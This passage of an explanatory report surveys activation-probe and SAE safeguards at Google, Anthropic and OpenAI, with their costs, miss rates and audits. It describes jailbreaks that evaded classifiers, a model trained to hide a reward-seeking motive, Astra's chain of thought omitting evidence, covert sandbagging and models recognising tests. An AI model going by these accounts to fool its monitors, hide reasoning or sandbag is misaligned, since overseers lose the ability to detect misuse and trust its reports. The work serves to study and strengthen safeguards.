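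Kramár and colleagues credit the separate job of getting probes into the product to a Google workstream called Gemini Introspection, with which they collaborated. They thank 15 of its members by name, about twice the number of authors on the paper. This suggests that for a company serving a model to the public, much of the work of adoption begins after the research has succeeded.

### What the probes miss, and where they run

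The selected probe missed 2.41% of a collection of known jailbreaks, but 42.46% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised by rewriting them as stories. Flash missed 20.65% of the disguised attacks. The probe also missed about a quarter of the attacks spread over several messages. Some of these misses may reflect wrong labels, but the team describes all its classifiers as far from robust and does not claim to have much reduced the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

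The project was also limited in scope. The probes use activations from a single layer, and only from the user's side of the conversation. A probe that also covered Gemini's reply might catch a request that looked harmless until the model began to answer it, but the team left that for later. Apart from results on public datasets, the team reports only on cyberattacks.

Little public information is available about the live system. Kramár and colleagues do not name the products or Gemini versions that use probes, or say whether the deployed system includes the cascade or what happens to a prompt after a probe flags it. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* reports that its safety researchers worked with Google's security teams to build monitors into AI agents used inside the company. It does not specify whether those monitors read activations or text, so it is not evidence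 that the use of probes has spread.

Outside researchers have described the deployment more cautiously than Google has. *GateWatch* (2026), a proposal for cheaper monitors, says Google and Anthropic have "explored deploying" probes in systems open to users. It also describes a problem that could bring SAEs back into use. A company may want to run many probes at once, and its staff would need to understand why each one fired. *GateWatch* builds its probes from a few selected SAE features so that each has a readable rule, though an ordinary activation probe was more accurate in one of its comparisons.

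Google may also have to retrain its probes when it updates Gemini. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), researchers had not systematically tested whether probes stay reliable after routine updates. Retraining on about 3,000 short examples should take little compute, and Google can reuse the labelled data, which takes the most work to produce, for every version of Gemini.

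## Anthropic's probe-based classifiers

Anthropic adopted activation probes for much the same reason as Google: they need far less computing power than a second language model. Its existing language-model classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, worked but used a lot of computing power. In January 2026 its researchers described a replacement in which a linear probe screens every exchange and a language model checks about one in 18. They took the basic idea from published research and built nearly everything else themselves. Anthropic has since introduced probes to detect cyberattacks, but it has been less specific about where it uses the new weapons safeguard.

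### The cost of the first classifiers

Anthropic calls these safeguards Constitutional Classifiers, after the "constitution" of written rules used to generate their training data. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making chemical weapons. Language models used the rules to write examples of permitted and forbidden conversations. Anthropic trained two classifiers on these examples, one for the user's prompt and one for the model's answer. In a May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers among its protections against misuse.

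According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026), the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased computing costs by 23.7% and made the model refuse another 0.38% of harmless queries.

### A study of cheaper monitors

A separate classifier has to process text that the main model is already processing. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested two ways for Anthropic to avoid this duplication. One was to train a linear probe on the main model's activations. The other was to retrain only the model's last layers as a classifier that shares the earlier layers' computation with the main model.

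The team trained the detectors to pick out requests for help with biological weapons, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The test set had about 6,500 harmful prompts, including 2,500 from people who had tried to break the first Constitutional Classifiers. For comparison, the team also trained smaller language models for the same task.

A probe that averaged the activations over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest of these models, which needed only 0.6% of the main model's computation. The average dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt, as Google also found. A second probe instead scored each token separately and kept a running average that favours recent tokens:

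aₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 aₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the score of token t, between 0 and 1, and the probe's output is the highest value of a. If three harmful tokens in a row score 1 after a run of zeros, a rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. If only one token scores 1, a reaches 0.5 and then falls. Google later used this Anthropic probe as a baseline.

The running-average probe performed at least as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, and added almost no computation. Retraining one final layer worked better, slightly outperforming a classifier that used 25% as much computation as the main model. The team estimated that the retrained layer used about 4%, but gave this figure only as an illustration because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture secret. Using either method as the first stage of a cascade reduced the computation needed for the strongest classifier more than tenfold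 without much loss of accuracy.

None of these results came from attacks aimed at the new detectors. The people who wrote the 2,500 prompts were attacking different models and knew nothing about the detectors. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might do worse than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model that the attacker is manipulating. A cascade adds another risk, because a prompt that fools the weak first stage never reaches the strong one.

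### Reading both sides of the conversation

The next study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), began with two kinds of attack that got past the first Constitutional Classifiers. Some attackers scattered a harmful request among harmless text. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that could not see the question. These attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of very hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another. The size of the gap worried the researchers, because attackers might find a disguise that does less damage.

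Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the prompt and repeats the check as the answer gets longer. Attackers found serious weaknesses in it at less than half the previous rate, but it cost 50% more to run.

To reduce the compute required, the team had a smaller language model screen every exchange and pass about 10% of them to the larger one. Together with a newer second-stage model and more efficient code, this cut compute by a factor of 5.4. The newer second-stage model alone cut it threefold. The small model used about 77% of the remaining compute because it still had to read everything, so it was the obvious part to replace with a probe.

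### Scoring an answer as it appears

The probes in Google's paper read only the user's side of a conversation. Anthropic's probe also has to score the answer while the model is producing it, so that the system can stop the answer partway. At each token, the probe joins the activations from every layer into one long list and takes the usual weighted sum, z. This needs more arithmetic than reading one layer, but far less than running even a small language model.

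To keep a single misread token from raising an alarm, as Google did with its rolling means, the team replaced each score during training with its average over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

In use, the probe keeps a running average like the one in the earlier study, because this requires storing one number instead of the last 16 scores.

The training labels cause another difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange while the probe has to score every token. If two exchanges open with the same harmless lines and only one exchange later turns harmful, an ordinary loss pushes the probe's scores on those lines up in one case and down in the other. The probe ends up giving the lines a one-half probability of being harmful, although they are harmless in both exchanges.

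The solution was to give the most weight to the tokens that the probe itself scores as most harmful. If ℓₜ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction at token t, the loss over n tokens is:

L = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ, where wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ) / (e^(z̄₁) + … + e^(z̄ₙ))

For example, three tokens with smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 2 get weights of about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987, so the loss depends almost entirely on the third token. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is 0.17, compared with 2.07 under equal weights, because the low scores on the first two tokens add very little. If the exchange is harmless, the loss is 2.10 instead of 0.74, so training penalizes the false alarm much more heavily. This suits a system in which one alarm can cut off the rest of an answer.

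The team tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break its safeguards. It set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The probe did worst without smoothing or weighting, better with either, and best with both. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or longer ones. The probe did worse when it used fewer layers. When it used all of them, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded.

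At this setting, the probe stopped more attacks than the small language model it was meant to replace, and almost as many as the larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It also flagged more scientific requests that were harmless, which would be a serious fault in a detector that refused requests by itself.

### The second stage

In the final system, an exchange goes to the Haiku classifier only if the probe's score passes a threshold. The system then combines their two scores:

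z = 0.55 × (probe's score) + 0.45 × (classifier's score)

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the result is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so the exchange would pass with a cut-off of 0. Anthropic's probe can let an exchange through by itself but cannot block one without the classifier. In Google's cascade, a sufficiently confident probe can flag a prompt without the language model, and the language model's output alone determines the result in uncertain cases.

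Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier let fewer attacks through than using either alone, because the two make different mistakes. Their scores on attempted attacks were less closely correlated than those of the two language-model classifiers. The team chose the best weighting for each pair on the test data itself, which makes the averages look slightly better than they should, but an equal weighting did nearly as well for this pair.

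### What the probe improved

The table compares the four designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A "serious weakness" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
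| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four designs. The probe accounts for a factor of about eight in that reduction. If the Haiku classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the earlier cascade used a third of a unit on every exchange and 1 unit on 10% of them, or about 0.43 on average. The new system sends 5.5% of exchanges to the same kind of classifier and uses almost no compute on the rest, for an average of about 0.055. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

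Most of the drop in refusals came before Anthropic added the probe. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop, from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05% with the final one. But when the team ran its own version of the original design, the refusal rate was only 0.073%. The two designs in between, which had no probe, both refused less than the final system. The measurements may cover different periods and models, so small differences mean little, but the results give no sign that the probe reduced refusals.

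Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, competing for rewards of up to $35,000, and found one serious weakness. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, defined in this test as one that worked on all eight questions. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break. It is uncertain whether it is harder to break than the cascade without a probe, because the counts of serious weaknesses are so small. At that cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 serious weaknesses on average, and one or none nearly half the time. A bounty programme can also miss universal jailbreaks, as it did with the earlier cascade, where expert testers outside the programme found some using a lot of effort and automated tools.

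Anthropic also claims that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal activations. The published tests don't establish this. Attackers in the final round failed against the probe and the classifier together, which doesn't show how well the probe alone would resist them.

### Shadow and live deployment

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call the test a shadow deployment, which normally means that a new system scores real conversations without acting on them. If that is the case here, 0.05% is the share of traffic that the system would have refused. The rate in live use could differ, partly because people often rephrase refused requests and try again.

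However, the researchers also write that the system "is used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5", and they label a chart of refusal rates as covering the first week after deployment. Anthropic's post describes the same month simply as "deployment". The system may have moved from shadow to live use around this time, but these statements don't establish that it did. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, an outside review of this work and Google's, describes probes as already deployed in the safeguards of leading models. For Anthropic's weapons classifiers, that claim was more definite than the paper's evidence supported.

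In a risk report the following month, Anthropic confirmed that live classifiers based on the constitutional design protected Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. It had repeatedly changed the classifiers to make them more robust and cheaper to run, and it generally ran a special bug bounty before deploying a major change. The new cascade fits this description well, but Anthropic did not mention probes when describing the classifiers.

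The evidence for cybersecurity is clearer. According to Cyber Security News, Anthropic introduced six probes alongside Claude Opus 4.6 to detect cyber misuse by measuring the model's activations as it generates a response. Fortune (2026) also reported that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag misuse in real time. Blocking the traffic was only a possibility at that stage, so the probes may at first have flagged misuse without blocking it.

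Anthropic kept using probe classifiers on its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it restricted to vetted partners. *Section 3*, an outside summary of part of that model's system card, says that monitoring for cyber misuse relied on probe classifiers similar to Constitutional Classifiers. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity in real time on all the company's generally released models. It says these classifiers run over inputs and outputs but doesn't specify whether they read text, activations or both.

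The low refusal rate may not carry over to newer models. Claude Fable 5 can pass flagged questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead of answering them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that this happens in under 5% of sessions. This is not directly comparable with 0.05% of traffic, because a session can contain many exchanges and the safeguards cover more subjects, but Anthropic had deliberately set the safeguards to be cautious. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards.

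From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which cites the company's August risk report. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so a better probe would not have helped. Anthropic later used another model to search the conversations, and its staff found no clearly concerning misuse in those they read.

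### What Anthropic borrowed and what it built

Anthropic's post presents the probes as an extension of its own interpretability research. There is some basis for this. Anthropic had earlier trained linear probes to recognise prompts that would trigger dangerous behaviour in "sleeper agents", models that otherwise appear safe. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the 2023 study of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the Pythia models, also led the design and testing of the new probe. He is another researcher who brought interpretability experience to a product safeguard that contains no SAE.

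The method draws on published work. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio for the linear probe, and describe their weighted loss as closely related to a probe by McKenzie and colleagues. Both methods concentrate training on the tokens that look most harmful. McKenzie and colleagues used the weights to combine the token scores into one score for the whole text, whereas Anthropic used them to weight the training penalty at each token, so that the probe could classify the text at every token. The Anthropic team adds that McKenzie and colleagues did not smooth the scores, but this seems to refer only to that one probe, since another of their designs averaged over a moving window.

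The paper does not mention using anyone else's probe code. Anthropic already had the system for generating training data, and it trained the probe on about a quarter of the examples because using more did not help. It fine-tuned the second-stage classifier from its own model and collected attacks through its own bounty programme. All the paper's authors worked at Anthropic. The paper names three core contributors to the probe and 14 contributors to the infrastructure for probes and classifiers, with two people on both lists. Google's paper also gave the impression that much of the work lay outside the probe itself.

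During testing, the team also found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through even when the classifiers were sound.

Google trained its probes on saved activations. Anthropic found that moving saved activations took longer than recomputing them, so it ran the language model while training the probes and tested several probes at once on the fresh activations. Much of the difference is probably because Google's probes read one layer, while Anthropic's read all of them, which means far more data to store for each token.

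Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, so protecting Sonnet 4.5 required a new probe. The Haiku classifier takes ordinary text as input, so in principle Anthropic can use the same one with any of its models.

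## OpenAI: SAE debugging and activation classifiers

OpenAI researchers have used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to work out why a model misbehaves, and have described their methods in detail. Since July 2026, the company has also run classifiers on the activations of publicly deployed models. These classifiers can interrupt an answer while the model is writing it. OpenAI has published very little about how they work, so outsiders cannot tell whether the SAE research contributed to them.

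### A "misaligned persona" in GPT-4o

Much of OpenAI's SAE work concerns what Betley and colleagues, working outside the company, called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned language models on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and found that the models then behaved badly on unrelated subjects too. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) extends the finding to other subjects and looks for its cause inside GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT.

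In one experiment, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance and then asked it for ten ways to make money quickly. Its first three ideas were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. The original GPT-4o suggested freelance work, selling valuables and short-term consulting.

The researchers used an SAE to compare the model's activations before and after the harmful fine-tuning. They trained the SAE on the base model underlying GPT-4o because they expected the relevant features to have formed during the initial training on raw text. The SAE has about two million features and reads one of the middle layers, according to OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*.

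The researchers ran a small set of open-ended prompts through both versions of the model and ranked the features by how much their activity had changed. They then tested the features at the top of the list by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction d to the activation a at every token:

a′ = a + s d

A positive s strengthens the feature and a negative s suppresses it. A second language model judged how many of the steered model's answers were misaligned.

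Fine-tuning on wrong answers raised one feature's activity notably more than fine-tuning on correct answers did. In ordinary web text, the feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, including a war criminal and a fictional villain, so the researchers named it the "misaligned persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, while suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Suppression removed nearly all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code, but less from the one trained on bad legal information.

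Steering in both directions gives good evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour, but the method is crude. At strengths high enough to cause misalignment, the model's answers were sometimes incoherent or broke off abruptly.

The December follow-up examined features that had become weaker. The one that weakened most is normally very active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's turns, and it seems to represent the tone of a helpful assistant. When OpenAI restored it, misalignment scores fell below 1% in all the fine-tuned models, and the answers stayed coherent. Many of the features that could repair a misaligned model had little effect when researchers suppressed them in an aligned one. Harmful fine-tuning therefore seems to strengthen one persona and weaken another, with different effects.

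OpenAI repaired the insecure-code model without an SAE, by fine-tuning it on just 120 examples of secure code, which brought its misalignment score down to 0%. The SAE helped OpenAI explain the fault, and OpenAI proposed monitoring SAE features during training as an early warning. This would be most useful if the features changed before the bad behaviour showed up in ordinary tests.

### Estimating which features caused an answer

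In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) point out that the features that change most in this comparison need not be the ones that produce the behaviour, and that testing all two million by steering would take too much compute. A developer may also have no healthy version of the model to compare with the misbehaving one. Their alternative, latent attribution, needs only one model and pairs of answers to the same prompt, one bad and one acceptable.

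The method estimates how an answer would change if a feature returned to its usual level. Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, d the feature's direction, and ā the average activation over many prompts. The feature's level at this token is a · d, and its usual level is ā · d. Let L be the model's loss on the answer, which rises as the answer becomes less likely.

To measure the effect exactly, one would have to set the feature to its usual level, run the model again and see how much L changed, for each feature in turn. Attribution uses the gradient g instead, which gives the slope of L with respect to each number in the activation. The slope along the feature's direction is g · d. Multiplying this by the change in the feature's level gives the estimate:

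change in L ≈ (g · d) × (ā · d − a · d) = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

This first-order approximation treats the loss as linear between the two levels. It saves a great deal of computation because all two million features use the same gradient.

With the activation (3, 4) and the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier examples, the feature's level is 5. If its usual level is 3 and the slope for a harmful answer is −0.1, returning the feature to normal would raise the loss by an estimated −(−0.1) × 2 = 0.2, making the harmful answer less likely. If the slope for a harmless answer to the same prompt is 0.05, the estimate is −0.1, so that answer would become more likely. The feature's score for this pair is the difference, 0.3. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average these scores over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs, which reduces the influence of any particular wording.

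A feature scores highly only if it was unusually active and made the bad answer more likely. The slope alone would also pick out features that could produce such an answer but were not active at the time. The estimate is poor when the slope changes a lot between the two levels, and other researchers have developed more elaborate versions of attribution for such cases.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers, then steered with each of the 100 highest-scoring features. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and an aligned one. More of the features chosen by attribution could push a model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. Many had recognisable themes, with associated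 words such as "fraudulent", "hacker" and "immoral".

The researchers repeated the test with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. Attribution again found more of the features that mattered, and the researchers were surprised that it ranked the same feature first as in the health experiment. This feature responds to emotionally charged political writing, and strengthening it makes a model's answers provocative and aggressive. Strengthening it in an aligned model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. Defenders of SAEs had hoped for this sort of discovery, because someone investigating the two faults separately would have had little reason to suspect a shared cause.

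However, the experiments compare ways of choosing SAE features and don't test SAEs against simpler tools, such as steering with the average difference between the two models' activations. This is also still a research use of SAEs, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing do not report that attribution led to a change in any model OpenAI released.

### Activation classifiers in GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in three versions: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol and Terra run with "newly added activation classifiers" that can stop an unsafe answer during generation. The classifiers are part of a monitoring system that covers two domains, cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI rated all three models High in both domains, so its rules require safeguards against severe harm.

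The classifiers monitor the model's activations as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the danger, the system ends the answer. Otherwise it resumes sending text, so a false alarm from the activation classifier should delay the answer rather than end it. Anthropic's cascade is similar in that its probe cannot block an exchange without the larger classifier.

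OpenAI reserves this pause for higher-risk uses. It also uses activation classifiers for a simpler task when monitoring all conversations with Sol and Terra. Together with an updated version of the topic classifiers from OpenAI's earlier models, they help decide whether a message concerns either of the two domains. Any message that a classifier flags goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model that compares the text with a list of threats and blocks high-risk answers.

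A flag from any topic classifier sends a message to the safety reasoner, so a dangerous message avoids the reasoner only if every classifier misses it. If two classifiers each miss 10% of such messages, together they miss only 1% when their mistakes are unrelated, but still 10% when they always miss the same messages. Anthropic had found that its probe made different mistakes from its language-model classifier, and a similar pattern could explain why OpenAI kept its old classifiers when it added activation classifiers. The disadvantage is that the reasoner also has to process the false alarms of both.

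Luna has no activation classifiers. It uses the older topic classifiers and the same safety reasoner. OpenAI says it matched the safeguards to each model's abilities but does not explain this difference. The work involved may have contributed, since OpenAI has to train and tune activation classifiers separately for each model. OpenAI rated Luna High in both domains and still released it without these classifiers, so it evidently did not consider them essential.

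OpenAI also gives a different reason for adopting the technique. Google and Anthropic wanted monitoring that used less computing power. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the activation classifiers among the changes that made GPT-5.6's safeguards more robust against cyber misuse, and does not mention savings. The activation classifiers may well need little computing power, but they were added to existing classifiers, so they would not by themselves have reduced the total used for monitoring.

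### What the tests measured

OpenAI tested the monitoring system on difficult examples from real traffic, its own investigations and synthetic data. The system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. In both domains it caught more when judging the model's output than when judging the prompt (79.8% versus 74.9% in cybersecurity). This gives some support to monitoring outputs as well as prompts, which Google had left for later.

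These results are for the whole chain of classifiers and the safety reasoner. OpenAI gives no figures for the system without its activation classifiers, so their contribution is unknown. It also does not report how often the system flags harmless conversations, which matters because a monitor can catch more attacks by flagging more conversations overall. OpenAI does acknowledge some inconvenience to legitimate users. Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and users can retry their prompts on a less capable model.

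The company also used over 700,000 GPU hours for automated searches for universal jailbreaks. The best one barely affected Sol's abilities. With blocking off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.6% for the normal model. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

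Outside testers had more success. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours, and the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. The institute had help that real attackers lack, including live feedback on the classifiers' decisions. OpenAI worked to block the specific attacks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. Activation classifiers may have made the system harder to break, but well-informed experts could still break it without much difficulty.

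### Astra and the limits of written reasoning

OpenAI kept the classifiers for GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. Astra is its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same design and the same two domains, and OpenAI has not reported using the classifiers against other kinds of harm.

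OpenAI put most of its new work on misuse into other safeguards, especially training Astra to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in one set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Because the model itself had become much harder to jailbreak, this result is weak evidence of how well the classifiers work.

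Astra also comes with a monitor for actions the user did not authorise, such as transferring private data. OpenAI says the monitor reads the model's actions, its conversation with the user and its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). But OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than Sol's. It is often shorter, and it tends to omit or play down the evidence a monitor needs.

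Astra depends less on written reasoning than Sol does. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without writing any reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the mathematics problems that take people 31 minutes. The equivalent time for Sol was under four minutes. The institute cautioned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result.

Astra also has more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI tested this with instructions such as to alternate between upper and lower case throughout the reasoning. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. Such control is undesirable because a model that can shape its reasoning might also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of it.

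Several results make these findings less alarming. Most of the evasion occurred when OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, and in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. Monitors with access to the model's actions were much better at detecting sabotage than those with access only to its reasoning. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

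The exception was deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. A wrong answer looks the same whether the model made a mistake or failed on purpose, so it is hard to tell which happened from the model's actions alone. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model sandbagged covertly.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need "alignment auditing techniques beyond examining the model's chain of thought", and the system card lists activation monitoring among the alternatives OpenAI is investigating. As written reasoning becomes less reliable evidence, developers have more reason to want white-box tools, because a model's activations may contain information missing from its text.

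OpenAI has not yet reported meeting that need. In 2025 it suggested that SAE features could give early warning of misalignment, but the alignment tests it describes for Astra are based on the model's actions and text. A classifier for hidden motives is probably also harder to train than one for cyberattacks. Security experts can write and label as many malicious requests as a developer needs, but nobody has a large collection of real cases of a model hiding its aims.

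### What OpenAI borrowed, released and kept private

OpenAI's researchers freely credit outsiders in their SAE work. They trace the autoencoders partly to a 2023 study by Cunningham and colleagues, and emergent misalignment to Betley and colleagues. Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe their attribution formula as standard, citing Neel Nanda among others. They contributed by applying it to SAE features and comparing good and bad answers to the same prompt. OpenAI reused outsiders' methods but had to train the SAE for GPT-4o itself.

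The SAE code and weights that OpenAI released in 2024 are for GPT-2. OpenAI did not announce a release of the GPT-4o SAE in its posts on misaligned personas. Instead, it pointed researchers to open-weight models that Turner and colleagues had made, for studying emergent misalignment. The attribution method is easier to reuse, because anyone can apply the formula to an open model that already has SAEs, such as Gemma 2.

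OpenAI discloses much less about the activation classifiers. It does not give their size, the layers they read, their training data, their thresholds or their running costs. They could be linear probes, attention probes like Google's, or classifiers built on SAE features. OpenAI says it left some details of its safeguards out of the system card because attackers might use them. That reason is less convincing for the false-alarm rate, since Google and Anthropic both published theirs.

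None of the 13 references in the GPT-5.6 system card is about probes. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI developed the classifiers independently, because a system card, unlike a research paper, need not cite its influences. Google and Anthropic had each published a working design six months before GPT-5.6 came out, so OpenAI could have used either one.

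## Anthropic's pre-release audits

Anthropic has been doing the kind of audit OpenAI now wants, which doesn't rely on a model's written reasoning. Since September 2025, it has reported examining the activations of new Claude models before releasing them. Its researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), steering and, since early 2026, a tool that translates activations into English. These methods have helped them trace faults to bad training data and fix problems during training. Their influence on release decisions is less visible, since Anthropic gives other reasons for releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 and for restricting Claude Mythos Preview.

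### The auditing game

Anthropic first practised on a model with a planted secret involving reward models, as described in its paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). A reward model imitates human judgement. Developers train a chatbot partly by having a reward model score its answers, so that the chatbot learns to write answers that score well. Reward models can make mistakes, which a chatbot could exploit if it knew about them.

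A red team at Anthropic invented 52 scoring mistakes, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. The team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents presenting these mistakes as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began exploiting the other five, which suggests that it had learned to seek high scores in general. At first it readily admitted this, so the red team also trained it to hide its motive.

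Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the red team had trained it. After exploring freely for some time, they learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the others. The three teams with access to a sample of the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which had no access to the data, failed.

The successful teams all found the few documents about reward models, which gave them the full list. The best-performing team found them after one researcher worked for 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence describing an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE features that activated. One feature responded to training text about reward models' mistakes.

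Anthropic then tried semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to that of a query. With the same sentence as the query, it found the documents just as well as the SAE had. Both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems misbehaving, so although the SAE had seemed to expose something the model was hiding, the two could be connected without looking inside the model.

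SAEs had a clearer advantage when an auditor started from a strange answer, such as an omelette recipe that included chocolate. Searching the training data for similar recipes only turned up more recipes. But while the model was writing its recipe, features for reward-model mistakes were active alongside those for cooking. The researchers switched the reward-model mistake features on and off and showed that these features helped cause the model to add the chocolate.

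Simpler methods also sometimes got the model to reveal its secret. Auditors could write the first words of its answer, or have it write the user's side of the conversation as well, since it had learned to keep the secret only as the assistant. Anthropic concluded that its work had not yet shown whether interpretability was useful in real audits. Four teams are too few to rank the methods, and a real model's faults may not trace back to a few documents.

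### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

Six months later, Anthropic used interpretability to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The model's *System Card* (2025) was Anthropic's first to include tests from mechanistic interpretability.

The tests addressed a problem with the company's other safety results. As training went on, Sonnet 4.5 had become more likely to remark that a scenario looked like a test, and models that make such remarks rarely misbehave. Its good results might therefore be weak evidence of how it would act in real use. Discarding every answer that mentions a test would not be enough if the model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

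The researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer of a version saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They then compared the features of an early version with those of the final one, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o. In scenarios designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, several of the features that had strengthened most concerned fakery or fiction. The team studied four features in detail:

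- fake or suspicious content
- fictional content and entities
- machine-generated text
- rationalism and AI safety, which responds to online discussion of AI risk among other things

Some of the other changes looked like real improvements. A feature for mystical and often harmful AI characters, for example, had weakened.

To find out whether recognising tests affected the model's behaviour, the researchers suppressed these four features, six similar ones, such as "living in a simulation or dream", and four directions found without an SAE. They found one of these directions by taking the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracting the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario". If the two activations were (3, 4) and (2, 1), the direction would be (1, 3). The subtraction cancels much of what the sentences have in common and leaves mainly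 the difference between fiction and reality. The researchers suppressed all the features and directions by steering, the method OpenAI had used.

| Scenarios | Answers that mentioned a test | Harmful actions, normal model | Harmful actions, with suppression | Harmful actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic temptations | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
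| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

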